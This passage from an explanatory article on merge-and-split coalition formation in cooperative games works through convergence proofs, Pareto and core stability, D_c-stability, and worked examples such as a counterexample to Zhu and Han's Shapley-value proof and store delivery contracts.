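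The process still stops. Suppose a step raises the highest value among the coalitions involved from 1 to 2. Sort the values of all coalitions in the partition from highest to lowest. Any values above 2 belong to coalitions not involved in the step and stay the same, and the new list has at least one more 2 than the old one. The new list is therefore higher at the first place where the two differ. Every step the highest-value rule permits is thus also an improvement in Apt and Witzel's leximin order, so the process cannot return to an earlier partition.

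The rule that compares lowest values fails m2 in the same way. A coalition worth 2 beats one worth 1, but adding an outside coalition worth 0 to each side makes both lowest values 0. This process also stops. Each step removes every participating coalition with the old lowest value and creates only coalitions with higher values, so the list, ordered from lowest to highest, improves at each step.

Apt and Witzel listed both rules as satisfying the monotonicity conditions in slides from 2006 and again in their 2007 preprint, but corrected the error in the later version of the paper. The conditions do hold if "higher" is replaced with "at least as high", but then irreflexivity fails and the players can alternate between equally good partitions forever.

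The Nash order also guarantees that the process stops even when some coalitions are worth 0. The values of the new coalitions in each step must have a positive product, so none of them can be 0. If any of the coalitions they replace was worth 0, the number of worthless coalitions falls. Otherwise, that number stays the same and the product of all the positive values rises. The process therefore never returns to an earlier partition.

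These arguments all find a ranking of whole partitions that improves at every permitted step. Such a ranking exists exactly when the process always stops. If there are no loops, one can rank each partition by the length of the longest sequence of steps starting from it, since that length decreases with every step. The m2 condition is convenient because the test for individual steps then provides the ranking directly.

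Game theorists use a similar tool, called a potential function, for games in which players choose actions instead of coalitions. Bacci and colleagues note that a potential guarantees convergence when players take turns choosing their best response to the others. They know of no equally general guarantee when all players respond at once. By contrast, if the relation satisfies m1, separate groups can merge or split at the same time and the partition as a whole still improves.

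### Can fairness decide the splits?

Zhu and Han use one test for merges and another for splits, so Apt and Witzel's proof does not apply to their process. Their splits depend on each player's Shapley value within the coalition S:

φᵢ(S) = Σ [ |T|! (|S| − |T| − 1)! / |S|! ] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)].

The sum covers every set T of other members, including the empty set. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of T arrive before player i, and the second is the value player i then adds. A negative Shapley value means that the player lowers the coalition's value on average over all orders. Zhu and Han take this as a sign of unfairness, either because the coalition treats the player badly or because the player is a burden on the others.

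Each round of their process starts with splits. A coalition first isolates its members with negative Shapley values. The others stay together only if none of them has a negative Shapley value in the smaller coalition. Otherwise, the whole coalition breaks up into single players. Pairs of coalitions then merge as long as this raises total value. The process is meant to end with a partition in which no player has a negative Shapley value and no two coalitions could raise their total value by merging.

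To prove convergence, Zhu and Han track two numbers for each partition. Ψ is the sum of all negative Shapley values, with the minus signs removed, and Φ is the total value. A partition ranks higher if Ψ is lower, or if Ψ is the same and Φ is higher. They also assume that no player alone has a negative value.

The splits reduce Ψ to 0, as the proof requires, because isolated players have Shapley values of at least 0 and the remaining members stay together only if their values are also at least 0. The merges then raise Φ, but the proof also requires them to leave Ψ unchanged. Zhu and Han state without proof that they do. This is wrong, because a merged coalition gives its members new Shapley values, some of which may be negative.

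A three-player game shows what can go wrong. Each player is worth 0 alone. Players 1 and 2 are worth 5 together, a pair of either one with player 3 is worth −10, and all three together are worth 6. If players 1 and 2 have formed a pair and player 3 is alone, merging all three raises the total value from 5 to 6, so the merge goes ahead.

In the grand coalition, player 3 joins first in a third of the orders and adds 0, joins second in another third and adds −10, and joins last in the remaining third and adds 6 − 5 = 1. Player 3's Shapley value is therefore (0 − 10 + 1)/3 = −3, and the next split removes player 3.

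| Partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Ψ | Φ | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3} | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | All three merge |
| {1,2,3} | 4.5 | 4.5 | −3 | 3 | 6 | Player 3 is isolated |

The process then repeats these two steps forever. It could not have settled in any other partition either. If all players are alone, players 1 and 2 can gain by merging. If player 3 is paired with either of the others, both members of the pair have Shapley values of −5. So none of the five partitions is both fair in Zhu and Han's sense and immune to further merges.

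In their abstract, they claim that the process converges to such partitions, but their main theorem allows endless cycles. According to the theorem, Ψ and Φ stay constant throughout any cycle, but in this game Ψ alternates between 0 and 3, and Φ between 5 and 6. Each full round ends with the grand coalition, so the process can look settled even though player 3 still has a Shapley value of −3.

Zhu and Han also report a simulation with ten players, four of them more productive than the rest. A single split turned a random starting partition into the coalition {2,3,4} and seven single players. No merge could then raise total value, and the partition did not change again. Since no merge took place, the run did not test the faulty step in the proof.

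Zhu and Han also added an amount to the coalition values in the simulated game so that no player would have a negative value alone. They write that this preserves both the signs of the Shapley values and the incentives to merge, but neither adding the same amount c to every coalition nor adding c per member preserves both in general. Adding c to every coalition reduces the gain from merging two coalitions by c, because they receive c twice when separate and only once when merged. Adding c per member leaves the incentives to merge unchanged, but raises every Shapley value by c and can turn a negative one positive.

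One repair is to allow a merge only if it raises total value and gives no member of the new coalition a negative Shapley value. After the first round of splits, Ψ would then stay at 0 and no further splits would occur. Each later merge would reduce the number of coalitions by one, so the process would have to stop. In the three-player game, it would stop at {1,2}, {3}, where total value is one unit less than the grand coalition could produce.

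The Pareto test on Shapley payoffs would also stop there, because player 3 would refuse a merge that cut its payoff from 0 to −3. If the players instead shared the extra unit equally, each would gain ⅓ and all three would agree to merge. Any split would then lower total value and fail the Pareto test, so the process would stop at the grand coalition.

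## How good is the partition at which the process stops?

The process stops when no single merge or split passes the test, but a better partition may still exist more than one step away. In some games, everyone would accept another partition, yet no sequence of permitted steps leads to it.

### What is true of every end point?

Apt and Radzik characterised merge-and-split-proof partitions for the total-value test. A partition P₁, …, Pₖ is merge-and-split-proof exactly when

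- v(Pᵢ) ≥ v(C₁) + … + v(Cₗ) for every coalition Pᵢ and every way of dividing it into parts C₁, …, Cₗ, and
- the values of any coalitions in the partition add up to at least the value of their union.

These conditions require only that no single split or merge raises total value, but they also rule out gains from several merges and splits made at once in different parts of the partition. Apt and Radzik call a partition Q *P-homogeneous* if each coalition in Q either lies inside a coalition of P or is a union of whole coalitions of P. They proved that P is merge-and-split-proof exactly when no P-homogeneous partition has a higher total value.

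The same holds for the Pareto test if each player's payoff depends only on that player's own coalition. Suppose a P-homogeneous partition made some player better off and no one worse off. The merge or split that formed that player's new coalition would pass the test by itself, so the process could not have stopped at P.

This comparison can leave out most partitions. If four players form the partition {1,3}, {2,4}, the comparison covers only four of the fourteen other partitions: the grand coalition, everyone alone, and the two partitions that split just one of the pairs. It leaves out the partition {1,2}, {3,4} because the coalition {1,2} contains one player from each pair.

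Good end points always exist. Under the total-value test, a partition with the highest total value is merge-and-split-proof because no step can raise the total further. Under the Pareto test, every Pareto-optimal partition is merge-and-split-proof because a permitted step would make someone better off and no one worse off. However, under either test, the process may stop at a partition that is not optimal.

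### Can the order of steps change the result?

Apt and Radzik give a four-player game in which {1,2} is worth 1, {1,3} is worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 0. If everyone starts alone, the result depends on whom player 1 joins:

| First merge | Final partition | Total value | Payoffs with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 | {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 1 | ½, ½, 0, 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | {1,3}, {2}, {4} | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

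Neither partition allows another step, because splitting the pair or adding anyone to it would reduce its value to 0. The loss from a bad first step can be arbitrarily large. If {1,3} were worth 100 instead of 2, the process could still stop at {1,2}, with 1% of the possible total.

This happens even under the total-value test, which gives no player a veto. Player 1 would have to leave player 2 before joining player 3, and that split would lower the total from 1 to 0. Moving player 1 directly from player 2 to player 3 would raise the total from 1 to 2, but the rules do not allow it.

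Under the Pareto test, a direct move would not help either, because player 2 would lose ½ and refuse. Both final partitions are Pareto-optimal with equal shares.

In this game, the order of steps affects which partition the process stops at, but not whether it stops. Bacci and colleagues list as an advantage of merge-and-split algorithms that the order does not affect convergence, which is true here only in the sense that the process stops in any order. Apt and Radzik proved that the process reaches the same partition in any order if a strictly D_c-stable partition exists, meaning roughly one where any group of players would do worse by arranging itself in any other way.

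### Can the process stop where everyone would accept a change?

In the earlier four-player game, where {1,2} is worth 3 and every other coalition is worth its number of members, each player gets 1 under equal shares in the partition {1,3}, {2,4}. Merging the pairs or splitting either one would still give everyone 1, so no one would gain and the process stops.

But {1,2}, {3,4} gives the players 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1. Players 1 and 2 would gain, and players 3 and 4 would lose nothing, so the process has stopped at a partition that is not Pareto-optimal.

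This is not a rare case in the game. Whether the process gets stuck depends on where players 1 and 2 start:

| Starting position of players 1 and 2 | Number of partitions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| In a pair with each other | 2 | The total is already 5, the highest possible |
| Both alone, or together with others | 5 | One merge or split can form {1,2} |
| In different coalitions, at least one of them with company | 8 | The process stops immediately at a total of 4 |

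From more than half of the fifteen partitions, the players therefore cannot make an improvement that would harm no one. They do reach a total of 5 if they all start alone or all start together.

The process gets stuck at {1,3} and {2,4} because every step must be a strict improvement. If the players also accepted steps that left everyone's payoff unchanged, these two coalitions could merge into the grand coalition, which could then split into {1,2} and {3,4}. But this rule would also allow the process to loop forever.

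Even when all players start alone, the process can stop at a partition that is worse for everyone than another. Suppose six players sit in a circle and share each coalition's value equally. The pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} are worth 4 each, the pairs {2,3}, {4,5} and {6,1} are worth 6 each, and every other coalition is worth its number of members. If players 1 and 2 merge, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, everyone's payoff rises from 1 to 2. Any further merge or split would cut someone's payoff to 1, so the process stops. If everyone had paired with their other neighbour, all six would have 3.

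### Would other kinds of steps help?

Apt and Radzik considered two more rules. A *transfer* moves some members of one coalition into another:

{T₁, T₂} → {T₁ without U, T₂ together with U}, where U is part of T₁.

An *exchange* moves players in both directions at once:

{T₁, T₂} → {T₁ without U₁ but with U₂, T₂ without U₂ but with U₁}.

As before, the new coalitions have to pass the test against the old ones.

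In the four-player game, transfers help in six of the eight partitions where the process gets stuck, because player 1 or player 2 is alone in each of those six. For example, from {1,3}, {2}, {4}, player 1 can leave player 3 and join player 2. Players 1 and 2 then receive 1.5 each, and player 3 still receives 1.

Transfers don't help in {1,3}, {2,4}. Moving player 1 to the other pair gives {1,2,4} and {3}, and moving player 2 gives {1,2,3} and {4}, so players 1 and 2 end up together but with an unwanted third player. No other transfer brings them together. Everyone still receives 1 after any transfer, so none passes the test. Removing the third player would take a further step, which the players never reach because the first transfer is rejected.

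An exchange works because player 2 replaces player 3 as player 1's partner in a single step. The pairs {1,3} and {2,4} become {1,2} and {3,4}, which raises total value from 4 to 5 and leaves no player worse off.

Apt and Radzik then extended the game to 2n players. The coalition of all odd-numbered players is worth n + 1, and every other coalition is worth its number of members. The players start in the pairs {1,2}, {3,4}, and so on. With six players, the coalition {1,3,5} is worth 4, but its members are in three different pairs. An exchange involves only two pairs, so it can bring together at most two of the three.

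Any rule that rearranges fewer than n coalitions at a time fails for the same reason. It leaves at least one pair unchanged, so that pair's odd-numbered player cannot join the others. Unless all the odd-numbered players are in one coalition, the total stays at 2n and no one gains. For example, a rule that could rearrange ten coalitions at once would work with twenty players but fail with twenty-two.

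Apt and Radzik concluded that the only rule certain to reach the highest total seems to be one that allows a change from any partition to any other with a higher total. Apt and Witzel left transfers and exchanges as a possible extension of their more general approach.

A rule can involve many coalitions and still be simple. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*, studied steps in which any set of players forms a new coalition if at least one of them gains, none of them loses, and no one they leave behind loses. The members left behind in each old coalition stay together. In the 2n-player game, all the odd-numbered players can leave their partners at the same time to form one coalition. Each of them then receives 1 + 1/n instead of 1, and each partner left behind still receives 1 alone.

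Sung and Dimitrov proved that a partition with no such step exists in every hedonic game. The players can start in the grand coalition and keep taking these steps, which never make anyone worse off, until none remains.

But such a partition need not be Pareto-optimal. In the six-player circle, players 2 and 3 would gain by forming a pair, but their current partners would refuse because their payoffs would fall from 2 to 1. No one accepts a payoff below 2, so everyone must stay paired with a neighbour. Only two partitions allow this, and moving from one to the other means replacing all three pairs at once. In a larger circle, more coalitions would have to change together.

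The players could avoid these traps by voting on whole partitions instead of separate steps, but finding a partition that everyone accepts can be hard. *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* (2010) shows that even checking whether the grand coalition is Pareto-optimal can be coNP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

*Algorithms for Stable Roommate with Externalities* (2025) describes two consent rules for students who want to swap places in shared rooms. One requires only the two students who move to agree, while the other also requires the consent of the roommates who stay. The Pareto test corresponds to the second rule, under which all four must consent.

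If players no longer need their roommates' consent to swap, every possible assignment may leave two players who want to swap. Aziz and Goldwaser show in *Coalitional Exchange Stable Matchings in Marriage and Roommate Markets* that this can happen even if each player only divides possible partners into good and bad ones. They also prove that stability against such swaps can conflict with a weak form of Pareto optimality.

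### How does this compare with other kinds of stability?

*The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) studies core stability, Nash stability, individual stability and contractual individual stability. These concepts differ in who may move and whose consent a move needs. The table also includes the strict core and Pareto optimality, and shows which concepts guarantee that no merge or split passes the Pareto test.

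| Concept | What must not exist | Always merge-and-split-proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict core | A possible coalition in which some members would gain and none would lose | Yes |
| Core | A possible coalition whose members would all gain | Yes, if no player is indifferent between two coalitions |
| Nash stability | A player who would gain by joining another coalition or being alone | No |
| Individual stability | A move of this kind that harms no one in the coalition the player joins | No |
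| Contractual individual stability | A move of this kind that harms no one in the old or new coalition | No |
| Pareto optimality | Another partition in which some players would gain and none would lose | Yes |

Every partition in the strict core is merge-and-split-proof. If a merge passes the Pareto test, the merged coalition has at least one member who gains and none who loses, so the old partition was not in the strict core. If a split passes the test, at least one player gains, and no one in that player's new coalition loses, so again the old partition was not in the strict core.

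The same reasoning shows that partitions in the strict core are Pareto-optimal. If another partition made a player better off and no one worse off, that player's new coalition would violate the strict core condition. In *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, Aziz and Brandl (2012) describe this implication as well known.

A core-stable partition can still allow a merge that passes the Pareto test, because core stability only rules out coalitions that all members strictly prefer. Suppose player 1 is worth 1 alone, player 2 is worth 2 alone, and they are worth 4 together. With equal shares, merging takes player 1 from 1 to 2 and leaves player 2 at 2. Staying apart is core-stable because player 2 does not gain from merging, but the merge passes the Pareto test because player 1 gains and nobody loses. If players were never indifferent between two different coalitions,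 this could not happen, because everyone in a new coalition who did not lose would gain.

The three kinds of stability based on single players' moves fail for a different reason. In the earlier game, three players produce 3 together but nothing alone or in pairs. The partition in which each player is alone is stable in all three senses, even though merging all three players would help everyone.

Conversely, a merge-and-split-proof partition need not have any of the six properties. In the game where {1,2} is worth 3, the process can stop at {1,3}, {2}, {4}. If player 1 left to join player 2, both would gain and player 3 would lose nothing. The partition therefore fails contractual individual stability, the weakest of the three single-player concepts, and therefore the other two. The same move shows that the partition is not in the core or the strict core and is not Pareto optimal.

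Requiring a partition to pass several stability tests doesn't guarantee that it is Pareto optimal. The partition {1,3}, {2,4} is both merge-and-split-proof and Nash-stable, yet switching to {1,2}, {3,4} would help two players and harm no one.

Aziz and Brandl give an even stronger example. In their four-player game, no group can move from {1,2}, {3,4} so that every member gains, even if members can join different coalitions at the same time. This condition, strong Nash stability, implies both Nash stability and core stability. No merge or split passes the Pareto test either. But {1,4}, {2,3} would make player 4 better off and leave the other three equally satisfied. Player 4 can't make this change without help from players who have nothing to gain.

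Merge-and-split-proof partitions always exist, and according to *Stability in Online Coalition Formation* (2023), so do Pareto-optimal partitions in every hedonic game. Core-stable partitions are not guaranteed to exist.

### What happens if abandoned partners have no veto?

In *Semi-stability in Roommate Problems*, Herings and Zhou (2026) use a three-player example in which no partition is core-stable. Players may form pairs or stay alone. Player 1 prefers player 2 as a partner, player 2 prefers player 3, and player 3 prefers player 1. All three prefer either partner to being alone.

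Suppose the preferred partner is worth 2 to a player, the other partner 1, and being alone 0. If any two players can form a pair whenever both gain, they never settle:

| Current partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3} | 2 | 1 | 0 | Player 2 leaves to join player 3 |
| {2,3}, {1} | 0 | 2 | 1 | Player 3 leaves to join player 1 |
| {1,3}, {2} | 1 | 0 | 2 | Player 1 leaves to join player 2 |

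After three changes, the players are back where they started. At each change, the two players in the new pair gain 1 each, and the abandoned partner loses 2.

Pareto-improving steps stop as soon as two players form a pair. If players 1 and 2 merge first, player 2 would like to replace player 1 with player 3, but player 1 would refuse because their payoff would fall from 2 to 0. The same happens with the other two pairs. All three partitions with a pair are Pareto-optimal, because one player in each pair has their preferred partner and could only lose by a change.

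In *Non-convergence to stability in coalition formation games*, Bonifacio, Inarra and Neme (2020) found what causes such cycles in games where players have strict preferences and prefer any permitted coalition to being alone. A new coalition can form whenever all its members gain, and the players they leave behind each become single.

A *ring* is a list of at least three coalitions in which each coalition overlaps with the next and all the players they share prefer the next. The first coalition counts as the next one after the last. In the three-player game, {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,3} is a ring because player 2 prefers {2,3} to {1,2}, player 3 prefers {1,3} to {2,3}, and player 1 prefers {1,2} to {1,3}. Bonifacio and colleagues proved that partitions can cycle exactly when the players' preferences contain a ring.

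A cycle can continue even if a core-stable partition exists. In an example that Bonifacio and colleagues take from Bogomolnaia and Jackson, the players have the same preferences over pairs but can also form the grand coalition. Each player ranks their preferred pair first, the grand coalition second, the other pair third and being alone last. Suppose these are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to each player.

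Each player gets 2 in the grand coalition, which is core-stable because one member of any pair would get only 1. But once a pair forms, its other member gets 3 and will not accept the grand coalition, so the players keep switching between pairs and never reach it. Bonifacio and colleagues compare this with three left-wing parties that could govern together but disagree about which two should form a government, so the country may have to hold another election.

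Giving abandoned partners a veto stops the cycle, but the process then reaches the grand coalition only if all three players merge at once. If players 1 and 2 merge first, they receive 3 and 1, and player 3 receives 0. Player 1 then refuses to let player 3 join, so the total stays at 4 instead of rising to the grand coalition's 6.

### When do players do better without the veto?

If the members of each coalition share its value equally, the players eventually stop even when partners can't veto a departure. Suppose a new coalition gives each member 3. Its members all received less than 3 before, and so did the partners they left, because their shares were equal. No one who already had 3 or more loses anything, and the number of players with at least 3 rises. The payoffs therefore improve in Apt and Witzel's leximin order, so the players cannot return to an earlier partition. They stop only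 when no coalition would make all its members better off, so the final partition is core-stable.

Bonifacio and colleagues prove that free deviations also lead to stability under several other division rules, including the Nash bargaining rule.

The six-player circle shows what a veto can cost. Without it, the players can leave the partition where everyone receives 2 and reach the one where everyone receives 3:

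| Change | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Player 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Players 2 and 3 form a pair | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Players 4 and 5 form a pair | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Players 6 and 1 form a pair | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Players 1, 4 and 6 lose 1 temporarily and then gain 2. If they could veto individual steps, they would avoid the loss but also miss the lasting gain.

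In other games, free deviations reduce total value. For example, two players in Aumann and Dreze's game would leave the grand coalition to get 4 each instead of 3, which would cut the total from 9 to 8. If the third player can veto the move, all three stay together.

### How much is the resulting stability worth?

A veto over splits may need outside enforcement, so it is most realistic when partners have signed a contract or share something that neither can take away. *Contractually stable networks* (Caulier, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2008) requires both the players who make a change and their original coalition partners to consent to it. Sung and Dimitrov give the example of criminal groups, which may be easier to join than to leave.

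*The Roommates Problem Revisited* makes a related argument about student housing. The usual definition of stability lets two students leave their roommates and move in together, but if all the rooms are full, they cannot do this without affecting someone else. The paper therefore recommends replacing core stability with Pareto optimality, and gives an efficient method for finding Pareto improvements from any existing assignment. Merges and splits, by contrast, may stop before reaching a Pareto-optimal assignment.

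An enforceable veto can also keep players in coalitions they want to leave. In a three-player example from Sung and Dimitrov, player 1 would rather be alone than in the grand coalition, but player 2 prefers the grand coalition to every alternative. Any split would harm player 2, so the grand coalition is merge-and-split-proof. This cannot happen if everyone starts alone, because player 1 would never agree to join a coalition worse than being alone.

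In the three-player circle, every partition with a pair has a total value of 3, so stopping creates no more value than cycling. If the players spend equal time in each pair, they average 1 each. If they stop at {1,2}, player 1 keeps 2, player 2 keeps 1, and player 3 keeps nothing. Stopping spares them from repeatedly changing partners, but it also makes the result of the first meeting permanent.

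Herings and Zhou propose a more limited way to stop such cycles. They call an outcome *semi-stable* if banning some pairs makes it stable and banning fewer of those pairs would leave no stable outcome. In the circle, banning only {2,3} makes the partition {1,2}, {3} stable. Player 1's veto has the same effect, because it prevents player 2 from leaving for player 3.

When a stable outcome exists, semi-stability requires no bans and selects only stable outcomes, whereas a veto can preserve an unstable one. In the game where {1,2} is worth 1 and {1,3} is worth 2, players 1 and 3 can form a stable pair and get 1 each. But if players 1 and 2 have already merged, player 2's veto keeps player 1 in that pair with only ½, and player 3 remains alone with nothing.

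## When do all sequences end in the same partition?

The final partition can depend on who merges first, but in some games every sequence of merges and splits ends in the same partition, wherever it starts. Apt and Radzik found a condition that guarantees this under the total-value test, and Apt and Witzel extended this result to every comparison relation that is irreflexive, transitive and monotonic.

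Computer scientists ask the same question about abstract reduction systems, also called rewriting systems. One of their tools is Newman's Lemma, which applies to processes that always stop. Under the lemma, each starting point leads to only one end point if, whenever two different steps are possible, further steps can bring their results back together.

Merges and splits can fail this condition. In the earlier game where player 1 can pair with either player 2 or player 3, no merge or split is possible after either pair forms, so the two resulting partitions cannot lead to a common one.

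Apt had earlier used Newman's Lemma to study games in which players eliminate strategies. For merges and splits, he and Witzel instead looked for properties of the final partition itself. Their theorem also covers all starting partitions at once, whereas Newman's Lemma alone would allow different starting partitions to lead to different final ones.

### What could a departing group do instead?

Suppose some players consider leaving a partition P and forming new coalitions among themselves. Their new coalitions make up a *collection* C, which need not include every player. A *defection function* specifies which collections players may form when they leave P. Apt and Radzik studied three main ones:

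| Defection function | What players may form | Which partitions are stable under the total-value test |
|---|---|---|
| D_c | Any collection, with any set of players | Those that pass the two-part test below |
| D_p | Any partition of all the players | Those with the highest total value |
| D_hp | Any partition that merges or splits coalitions of P | The merge-and-split-proof ones |

To decide whether the departing players would do better, Apt and Radzik compare C with the way P divides the same players. They call this division "C in the frame of P" and write it C[P]. If U is the set of departing players and P consists of P₁, …, Pₖ, then

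C[P] = {P₁ ∩ U, …, Pₖ ∩ U}, leaving out any empty sets.

For example, let P be {1,2}, {3,4}, and suppose players 1, 2 and 3 consider forming {1} and {2,3}. P puts players 1 and 2 in one coalition and player 3 in another, so C[P] is {1,2}, {3}. Under the total-value test, the three players compare v({1}) + v({2,3}) with v({1,2}) + v({3}).

Player 3 currently belongs to {3,4}, but this comparison uses the value of player 3 alone, so it does not measure what player 3 would give up by leaving player 4.

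### Weak and strict D_c-stability

In their 2006 paper, Apt and Radzik call a partition P D_c-stable if no collection has a higher total value than P's division of the same players:

total value of C[P] ≥ total value of C, for every collection C.

This is the weak version, which allows ties. A weakly D_c-stable partition has the highest possible total value, because C can be any other partition of all the players, in which case C[P] is P itself.

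The strict version requires C[P] to be better than C whenever the two differ. For a general comparison relation, this means

C[P] ▷ C, for every collection C with C[P] ≠ C.

The exception is necessary because nothing can be strictly better than itself. Apt and Radzik already had a strict version, but it exempted only collections of whole coalitions of P, which is too narrow. If P contains {1,2} and player 1 leaves alone, C and C[P] are both {1}, so a strict inequality is impossible. Apt and Witzel corrected this by excluding every case in which C[P] = C.

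Apt and Witzel use only the strict version and call it simply "D_c-stable", so the name refers to the strict version in their paper and the weak version in the other.

### A two-part test

Checking every collection would take a long time, but Apt and Witzel prove that two conditions are enough. A partition P is strictly D_c-stable exactly when it meets both:

- **Inside condition:** if A and B have no members in common and lie inside the same coalition of P, then {A ∪ B} ▷ {A, B}.
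- **Crossing condition:** if a coalition T contains players from two or more coalitions of P, then the pieces into which P divides T are preferred to T.

Under the total-value test, the inside condition is v(A ∪ B) > v(A) + v(B), and the crossing condition is v(T ∩ P₁) + … + v(T ∩ Pₖ) > v(T). Replacing > with ≥ gives the test for the weak version.

For the partition {1,2}, {3,4}, there are 36 collections C that differ from C[P]. The two-part test needs only 11 comparisons, two for the inside condition and nine for the crossing condition.

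These comparisons are enough because two kinds of improvement can turn any collection C into C[P]. The first splits every coalition that crosses a boundary of P into its overlaps with the coalitions of P. The second merges all pieces that lie inside the same coalition of P. For example, if P is {1,2}, {3,4}, splitting turns {1,3}, {2,4} into {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, and merging then gives {1,2}, {3,4}. Each split is an improvement by the crossing condition, and each merge is one by the inside condition, so C[P] is preferred to C by monotonicity and transitivity.

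### Why does every sequence end there?

Suppose P is strictly D_c-stable. The proof that every sequence ends at P has three parts.

**No step leads away from P.** Merging coalitions of P would create a coalition that crosses P's boundaries, and under the crossing condition, the separate coalitions are better. Splitting a coalition of P would also make things worse, by the inside condition.

**Every other partition allows a step.** Let Q be a partition other than P. Then some coalition B of P is missing from Q. Consider the coalitions of Q that contain members of B.

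- If one of them also contains a player from outside B, it crosses a boundary of P. By the crossing condition, it can split along the boundaries of P.
- If none of them contains an outsider, they all lie inside B. There must be at least two, because B itself is not in Q. By the inside condition, any two of them can merge.

**The process has to stop.** Since it always stops and cannot stop at any other partition, it stops at P.

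It follows that P is the only D_c-stable partition, and that P is preferred to every other partition of all the players.

The proof also shows that merging two coalitions at a time is enough to reach P. However, a coalition may have to split into more than two parts at once. In the earlier game where three players are each worth 1 alone, 0 in any pair and 2 all together, the partition {1}, {2}, {3} is strictly D_c-stable, but the grand coalition can reach it only by splitting three ways.

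### An example under the Pareto test

Apt and Radzik describe a family of games in which players belong to fixed blocks. Suppose the blocks are {1,2,3} and {4,5}. A coalition S inside one block is worth |S|², and a coalition with players from both blocks is worth 0. If members share this value equally, each member of a coalition inside one block gets |S|²/|S| = |S|, so a player alone gets 1, each member of a pair gets 2, and each member of {1,2,3} gets 3.

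The partition {1,2,3}, {4,5} passes both parts of the test under the Pareto order. When two coalitions in the same block merge, every member gains. When a coalition with players from both blocks splits into one part per block, every member's payoff rises from 0 to at least 1. The table shows one possible sequence.

| Step | New partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
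| Start | {1,4}, {2,5}, {3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 4 separate | {1}, {2,5}, {3}, {4} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 merge | {1,3}, {2,5}, {4} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 2 and 5 separate | {1,3}, {2}, {4}, {5} | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 joins players 1 and 3 | {1,2,3}, {4}, {5} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Players 4 and 5 merge | {1,2,3}, {4,5} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Players 4 and 5 could have merged before player 2 joined the others, or players 2 and 5 could have separated first. The process would still have ended with the same two blocks.

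If a coalition S inside a block is worth |S| instead of |S|², each member gets 1 whatever the coalition's size, so merges inside a block no longer help anyone. Coalitions that cross the boundary still split, but the process can now stop at any of the ten partitions that keep the blocks apart. All ten are weakly but not strictly D_c-stable.

### How demanding is this under the Pareto test?

Under the Pareto test, a strictly D_c-stable partition must be at least as good for every player as every other partition. If payoffs depend only on a player's own coalition, each player must therefore be in one of the best coalitions he or she could belong to. This condition is much stronger than Pareto optimality, which allows a player to do better in another partition as long as someone else does worse there.

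Even two players may not agree on a best partition. Suppose again that player 1 is worth 4 alone, player 2 is worth 1 alone, and they are worth 6 together. With equal shares, each gets 3 in the pair, so player 1 prefers to be alone and player 2 prefers the pair. No strictly D_c-stable partition exists, and the process stops wherever it starts because any change would make one player worse off. Under the total-value test, the pair is strictly D_c-stable because the players are worth 6 together and only 5 in total apart, so they always end up together.

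Apt and Witzel give a hedonic game in which the players do agree. Each player belongs to a fixed group of friends, prefers coalitions with more friends, and ranks any coalition with a stranger last. Every sequence therefore ends in the partition made up of these groups.

Apt and Witzel also give a trade example in which each player wants only one type of good, which only that player's friends own. Strangers neither help nor harm the player, so ties would make the crossing condition fail. They avoid this by assuming that a player prefers the smaller of two coalitions that would give the player equally good bundles.

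Players may fail to reach the best partition even when they all agree on which one it is. In the six-player circle, everyone gets the highest possible payoff of 3 in {2,3}, {4,5}, {6,1}. But players 1 and 2 get 2 each as a pair and only 1 each alone, so the pair {1,2} violates the crossing condition. This is why the process can stop at a partition where everyone gets only 2.

### Transport contracts by chain or by city

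Apt and Radzik apply their theorem to stores that share delivery contracts. They measure the value of a coalition S by how much its members save compared with having separate contracts:

v(S) = the sum of the members' separate costs − the cost of a joint contract for S.

They assume that adding stores from the same city lowers the cost per store, that the cost per store is always lower when all the stores on a contract are in the same city, and that changing contracts is free. The first assumption gives the inside condition for the partition by city, and the second gives the crossing condition. The stores therefore end up with one contract per city, even if they start with one per chain.

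In the earlier example with two stores in Paris and two in Lyon, a store with its own contract pays 10. Suppose a contract that covers both cities costs 11 per store for three or four stores, as it does for two. Then the savings are as follows:

| Stores on one contract | Cost | Saving | Saving if they contract by city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in the same city | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| One in each city | 22 | −2 | 0 |
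| Two in one city and one in the other | 33 | −3 | 4 |
| All four | 44 | −4 | 8 |

Two stores in the same city save 4 together and nothing apart, so the inside condition holds. Every contract that covers both cities saves less than splitting it into one contract per city, so the crossing condition holds too. If stores on a contract share its cost equally, each store pays 8 on a city contract, 10 alone and 11 on a contract that covers both cities, so the result is the same under the Pareto test.

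The second assumption is stronger than it may seem, because it requires a contract across cities to cost more per store than serving the stores in each city separately, even where a chain has only one store in a city. Each chain would therefore save money by breaking up its contract, even without an agreement with the other chain.

Suppose instead that contracts across cities cost 9.5 per store. A chain's two stores now pay 19 together, which is less than the 20 they would pay separately, so neither chain contract splits. Merging the two chain contracts saves nothing, since the four stores would still pay 38. The process stops there, although contracts by city would cost only 32.

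### Groups in wireless networks

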